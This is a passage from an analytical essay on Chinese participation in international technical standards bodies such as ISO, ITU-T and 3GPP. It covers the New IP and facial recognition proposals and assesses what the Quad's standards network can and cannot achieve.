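The Quad leaders did not name China in the Principles or when they launched the network. The idea that both respond to China comes mainly from commentators. Sheehan and Feldgoise (2023), in *What Washington Gets Wrong About China and Technical Standards*, suggested that the United States and its allies could form a partnership, built partly on the Quad's 2022 initiative, to watch for Chinese manipulation of standards bodies. How useful this monitoring would be depends on what China does in those bodies, which researchers disagree about.

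### China's plans

"China Standards 2035", the best-known name in this debate, was a research project that never became a policy. The Standardization Administration of China launched it in 2018 to recommend better ways of setting standards. Its recommendations leaned towards a stronger role for industry within a state-guided system. According to Sheehan and Feldgoise, the recommendations set off intense infighting among officials, and the government never fully adopted them.

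The policy came in October 2021, when the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council published the National Standardization Development Outline. Its 35 sections cover everything from rural toilets to quantum information. An English translation by a European project in China, SESEC's *Outline for National Standardization Development* (2021), lists these targets for 2025:

- China converts more than 85 per cent of international standards into domestic ones.
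- More than half of key technology and applied science projects produce research on standards.
- A national standard takes less than 18 months to develop on average.
- China has more than 50 national bases for innovation in technical standards.

Translators disagree about what the 50 per cent target for research projects measures. Georgetown University's CSET, in its translation of the *National Standardization Development Outline*, renders it as the share of standards research within the projects.

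None of these numbers measures Chinese influence abroad, and meeting the 85 per cent target would make China's standards more like other countries'. Sheehan and Feldgoise consider that target unrealistic for the foreseeable future. Other sections set out the international ambitions, without numbers. The government wants closer cooperation with countries in its Belt and Road infrastructure programme, mutual recognition of standards, and translations of Chinese standards for construction projects abroad. It says companies should lead this work with state guidance, but it also puts all standards work under the Party's overall leadership and tells provinces to include it in performance evaluations.

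AI comes first in the Outline's list of fields for standards research. In 2024 four Chinese government bodies set a goal of producing at least 50 new national and industry AI standards by 2026 and helping to write at least 20 international ones. In Shanghai in July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization and presented a Global AI Governance Action Plan. The plan supports work on AI standards through ITU, ISO and IEC, the same bodies that the Quad's network monitors.

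### Subsidies, coordinated votes and agreements abroad

The Outline calls for government subsidies for standards work, particularly on emerging technologies, according to the US International Trade Administration's summary, *China National Standardization Development*. Sheehan and Feldgoise report that Chinese companies receive money for each proposal they submit to an international body. This has led to a large number of weak proposals. Committees often reject them quickly, but they still take up time, and some American companies have left ITU-T partly for this reason.

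China's funding for good proposals probably matters more. Engineers who write an early draft often have an outsized effect on the final standard. The Chinese government gives companies the money and technical staff to write these drafts, which does not necessarily break any rule.

The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Chinese participants at two telecommunications meetings had instructions to vote for Huawei's proposal. The American think tank ITIF wrote in its *Comments to the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights* (2023) that no country other than China can put comparable pressure on both its own companies and foreign governments.

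The US-China Business Council, a business group, points out that China also seeks committee posts, which bring influence over the agenda and the discussion (USCBC 2021).

China has signed many memorandums on mutual recognition of standards with Belt and Road countries, but Chinese standards experts regard them as having "no substance", according to Sheehan and Feldgoise. Railway loans can have more effect because the loan packages often require Chinese standards, which may leave the borrower dependent on Chinese companies for maintenance. Sheehan and Feldgoise found few documented cases outside railways.

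China can also use an international body to protect its home market. If ITU-T approves a Chinese standard, the government can require it at home and point to the WTO rule that favours international standards. Foreign companies then have to redesign their products, and their governments have a weaker case at the WTO.

### Chinese influence in each body

The available figures measure different things. Sheehan and Feldgoise give China's committee memberships and secretariats in ISO. The Indian think tank ORF counted 3GPP's members by country in 2022, using 3GPP's website. For ITU-T, the list in ITU (2021) allows a count by author of the last 50 of the 105 papers filed for one meeting of the multimedia study group.

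| Body | What the figure counts | China | Quad countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO | Secretariats, 2021 | 69, in sixth place | The United States and Japan each held more |
| ITU-T | Authors of the last 50 papers for one meeting, April 2021 | 31 | United States 3, Japan 3 |
| 3GPP | Individual members, 2022 | 210 of 782 | United States 60, India 55, Japan 42 |

China took part in 465 ISO committees and subcommittees in 2005 and 668 in 2021, when it ranked third behind the United Kingdom and Germany. But it held slightly fewer secretariats in 2021 than in 2016, so its leadership had not kept growing with its participation.

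The ITU-T figure is the most lopsided, but it covers one meeting of one group. Many of the Chinese papers updated existing drafts, on subjects such as internet television and augmented reality for museum pieces. A Huawei employee, Noah Luo, chaired the group and was chairing its successor in January 2025, according to ITU (2025). The group also writes AI standards, and in April 2021 it took up a China Telecom proposal on using AI to find surface defects on production lines. The joint ISO/IEC committee on AI, by contrast, has an American secretariat.

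If every 3GPP member voted, Chinese members would have 27 per cent of the votes. Even voting together, they would fall just short of the about 29 per cent needed to block a proposal, and far short of the 71 per cent needed to pass one. American, Indian and Japanese members together would have 20 per cent. Actual shares would differ, because not every member attends and 3GPP caps the votes of each corporate group. The national totals are also imprecise, because a multinational can join through a European subsidiary.

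A high count of proposals or patents does not amount to control over a standard. Subsidizing each proposal inflates the number submitted, and a simple count gives a spelling correction the same weight as a new radio design. Patent counts can be inflated too, because companies themselves declare which of their patents a standard needs. Even a valid patent earns its owner royalties but no extra vote on the standard's next version.

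The 2020 Los Angeles Times opinion article *How the West could win a technological 'shadow war' with China* attributes China's growing share of 5G patents to Beijing's intervention at the ITU. But 3GPP, not the ITU, writes the detailed 5G specifications.

### New IP

The Internet Protocol (IP) defines how networks address and forward packets of data. In September 2019 Huawei, China Mobile, China Unicom and China's industry ministry asked ITU-T to begin work on a new system, according to the Internet Society (2020). Huawei called it New IP.

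Huawei wanted addresses that could identify a person, service or piece of content as well as a device. It also wanted networks to guarantee delivery times, which today's internet does not do. One of its examples was remote surgery, where a command would have to arrive within 50 milliseconds (Badran, *Internet Evolution Approaches at ITU-T*, presentation for the Internet Society, 2022).

Badran objected that a redesign outside the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the open body that maintains the protocol, could split the internet into networks that do not work together. European operators also feared having to replace equipment before it had paid for itself. Other critics had political objections. The DNS Research Federation's *Standards* warns that packets carrying more information about users and content would allow new forms of control.

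According to ITIF, China tried to build a coalition. It wanted Asian countries to present the initiative jointly, but it could not get them to agree, so it persuaded Malaysia to lead instead. It also used technology projects to win support in Africa.

In July 2020, New IP's proponents renamed it "Future Vertical Communication Networks" without changing the text of the proposed study questions. That December, Huawei and two Chinese operators filed a paper on the "fundamental differences" between the renamed project and New IP (ITU, 2020). The two study groups concerned refused the work the same month and agreed not to discuss New IP again before ITU-T's assembly in March 2022. The United States had joined the opposition late, after companies warned it, and worked with the European Union and others to stop the proposal.

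The DNS Research Federation says supporters of the idea split it into smaller proposals and were still submitting them to ITU-T and the IETF in July 2022. Badran gives the example of a "polymorphic" network, proposed in March 2021. It is hard to say whether such proposals continue a single campaign or are separate research on similar problems. One of Badran's own objections to the polymorphic network was an ordinary technical one, that the research was too immature for a standard.

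### Facial recognition in ITU-T

In September 2017 China Telecom proposed that the multimedia group write requirements for face recognition systems, according to ITU (2017). In November ITU registered a work item on face recognition in visual surveillance, which probably grew out of that proposal.

ITIF says the draft required a database of facial features that included race, skin colour, birthmarks and scars. Its suggested uses included police checks in public places and comparing a list of fugitives with the local population. Human rights lawyers said the draft went beyond technical specifications into policy.

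The Financial Times reported on the work in late 2019, using leaked documents. ITU standards are voluntary, but developing countries often adopt them as policy, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese tech companies are shaping UN facial recognition standards*.

ITU's *Requirements for face recognition application in visual surveillance systems* (2017) records that the work item moved to the traditional approval process in March 2020. After that, a single state could block approval. Canada and the United States filed a joint paper that June on how to proceed, according to ITU's *F.FRAVSReqs* (2020), but the experts reached no consensus.

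In April 2021 nineteen European countries and the European Union proposed ending the work, according to ITU's *F.FRAVSReqs* (2021), and the United Kingdom separately proposed deleting it. The group agreed to stop that month. ITU's entry lists no reason. Luo, the Huawei employee, was chairing the group, so a Chinese chair was not enough to save the draft.

Chinese work on surveillance continued in other forms. At the same meeting, the group submitted a standard for software-defined cameras for approval, according to ITU (2021). China Telecom and Huawei had helped write it. The group also started work on requirements for intelligent surveillance cameras, which the two companies had proposed with China Mobile.

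China's opponents stopped both New IP and the facial recognition draft before the Quad announced its network. No Quad country signed either of the April 2021 proposals to end the facial recognition work.

### Is China capturing the standards bodies?

Many American policymakers believe that China is trying to dominate international standards, according to the Atlantic Council's *Standardizing the future* (2021). Senator Mark Warner, quoted in ITIF (2021), feared that "China is setting the standards for the future". According to a summary by USCBC, which represents American companies in China, the Biden administration's 2023 standards strategy accuses China of undermining standards processes and using economic coercion to promote its own standards.

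Sheehan and Feldgoise think this is wrong about most of what happens. They reviewed comments that 15 American private-sector organisations, mainly industry associations, sent to NIST for a study Congress ordered. Only one described a case of undue Chinese influence, and two more said there was cause for concern. Standards professionals privately told them that Chinese participants usually follow the rules. Sheehan and Feldgoise call their conclusion tentative, partly because companies may have kept quiet for fear of retaliation in China or an excessive response in Washington.

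The two sides disagree less about ITU-T than about the rest of the system. Sheehan and Feldgoise accept that ITU-T's procedures are weak and that geopolitics can drive its decisions. ITIF considers ITU-T the main venue for harmful Chinese proposals, but thinks open procedures protect ISO, IEC and 3GPP. ITIF's *America's National Security Concerns Over China Shouldn't Imperil Its Leadership* (2023) also criticises US security officials for treating Chinese participation as a threat in itself.

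New IP and the facial recognition draft fit this narrower view, since both were failed attempts in ITU-T. But they are well known because people noticed them in time. A one-sided standard that passed unnoticed would not appear in this debate, so the rate of successful manipulation is uncertain.

Some scholars worry more broadly that even if Chinese companies follow every rule, their royalties and the cost of switching away from their technology strengthen a state that uses standards as industrial policy. That would be a reason to oppose even good Chinese proposals. The Principles offer little support for doing so, because the Quad governments endorsed the WTO's rule against favouring any supplier or country.

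### China's account and its criticism of the Quad

In the Outline, the Chinese government presents standards as a way to improve quality and competitiveness at home and to build "win-win" partnerships abroad. It promises to support developing countries and to let foreign-owned companies take part in Chinese standards work. It is also open about commercial advantage. The state newspaper Global Times quoted an analyst saying that better standards work would give Chinese companies a head start in fields where they lead, such as 5G.

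Chinese scholars criticised the Quad after its foreign ministers met in Atlanta in October 2026. *Quad's economic coercion claims slammed for double standards* (Deng and Chu, 2026), also in Global Times, reports that Xin Qiang of Fudan University accused the group of turning trade into a security issue. Chen Hong of East China Normal University said that China should not be "the unnamed central subject of every meeting" if the Quad is not directed against it. US Secretary of State Marco Rubio had denied that the Quad was an anti-China coalition, but said the ministers were concerned about behaviour that came repeatedly from one country.

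These scholars were discussing supply chains and export controls, not technical standards, but Chen's point about the members' different interests applies to standards too. India values its independence from Washington, and Australia exports a great deal to China, so the four members may not agree on which Chinese proposals to oppose.

### What the Quad can and cannot reach

The Quad's network is best suited to stopping bad proposals in ITU-T. The four members need it for early warning, since Washington learned of the New IP proposal late. Any one of them could already block a text on policy without the network. ITIF recommends that like-minded governments coordinate against such proposals at ITU.

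The Principles could help the Quad governments when China presents an ITU-T text as an international standard in a trade dispute. The governments could argue that the text fails the WTO's tests for international standards if its drafters ignored sustained objections. But the Principles would add no legal force to that argument or to a complaint about forced technology transfer.

The Quad has done much less to fund participation in standards work. Keeping one engineer in committee work costs more than $300,000 a year, according to one estimate that Sheehan and Feldgoise cite. At that rate, a hundred engineers would cost over $30 million a year, more than the roughly $20 million committed to the Quad's network project in Palau. In May 2026, the ministers promised a dialogue on the standards workforce but no funding. Sheehan and Feldgoise recommend paying the travel and salary costs of small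 companies and civil society groups, and easing visas for meetings in the United States. Each government could act on these recommendations without the Quad.

The network also cannot stop China from exporting its domestic standards through infrastructure. When a government accepts a Chinese loan for a railway, it chooses the standard in the contract, without a committee vote. A competing infrastructure offer would have more effect. The Palau project is one such offer, but it is small and separate from the network.

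Europe's absence also limits the Quad's approach. European members made up about half of 3GPP by ORF's count, and European governments led the final push against the facial recognition draft. Sheehan and Feldgoise propose building on US-EU cooperation as well as on the Quad.

India's own record complicates the Quad's position. ORF thinks India's standards organisation probably took its 5G standard, 5Gi, to ITU to put pressure on 3GPP, which had left India's rural coverage requirement out of an early release. Critics of New IP object to the same tactic of taking a proposal to whichever body seems most willing to accept it. India made a limited request to meet a practical need, while Huawei wanted to redesign the internet, but both used ITU to get around an industry-led body.

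### Does the Quad politicise standards?

The Quad governments could weaken the industry-led process they promise to defend if they agree on positions in advance. If they pressed their companies to vote together in 3GPP, they would be doing what critics accuse China of doing. Other countries might then form blocs of their own. USCBC warns that splitting standards work into American and Chinese camps would hurt American companies. Sheehan and Feldgoise consider an American overreaction the greater risk to the system at present.

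The best reply is that governments already make the decisions in ITU-T. Industry spotted the problem with New IP and governments blocked the proposal, so official coordination helped keep internet standards in the open body where engineers develop them. Sharing information also leaves each company and national body free to decide for itself.

This reply is much weaker for ISO, IEC and 3GPP, where the procedures are sounder and companies or national bodies can defend themselves. In those bodies, the governments would do less harm by funding experts and passing on warnings than by agreeing on how to vote. Outsiders cannot tell which of these the network does. Sheehan and Feldgoise want any monitoring partnership to work closely with the standards bodies and to track the behavior of the United States and its allies there as well as China's.
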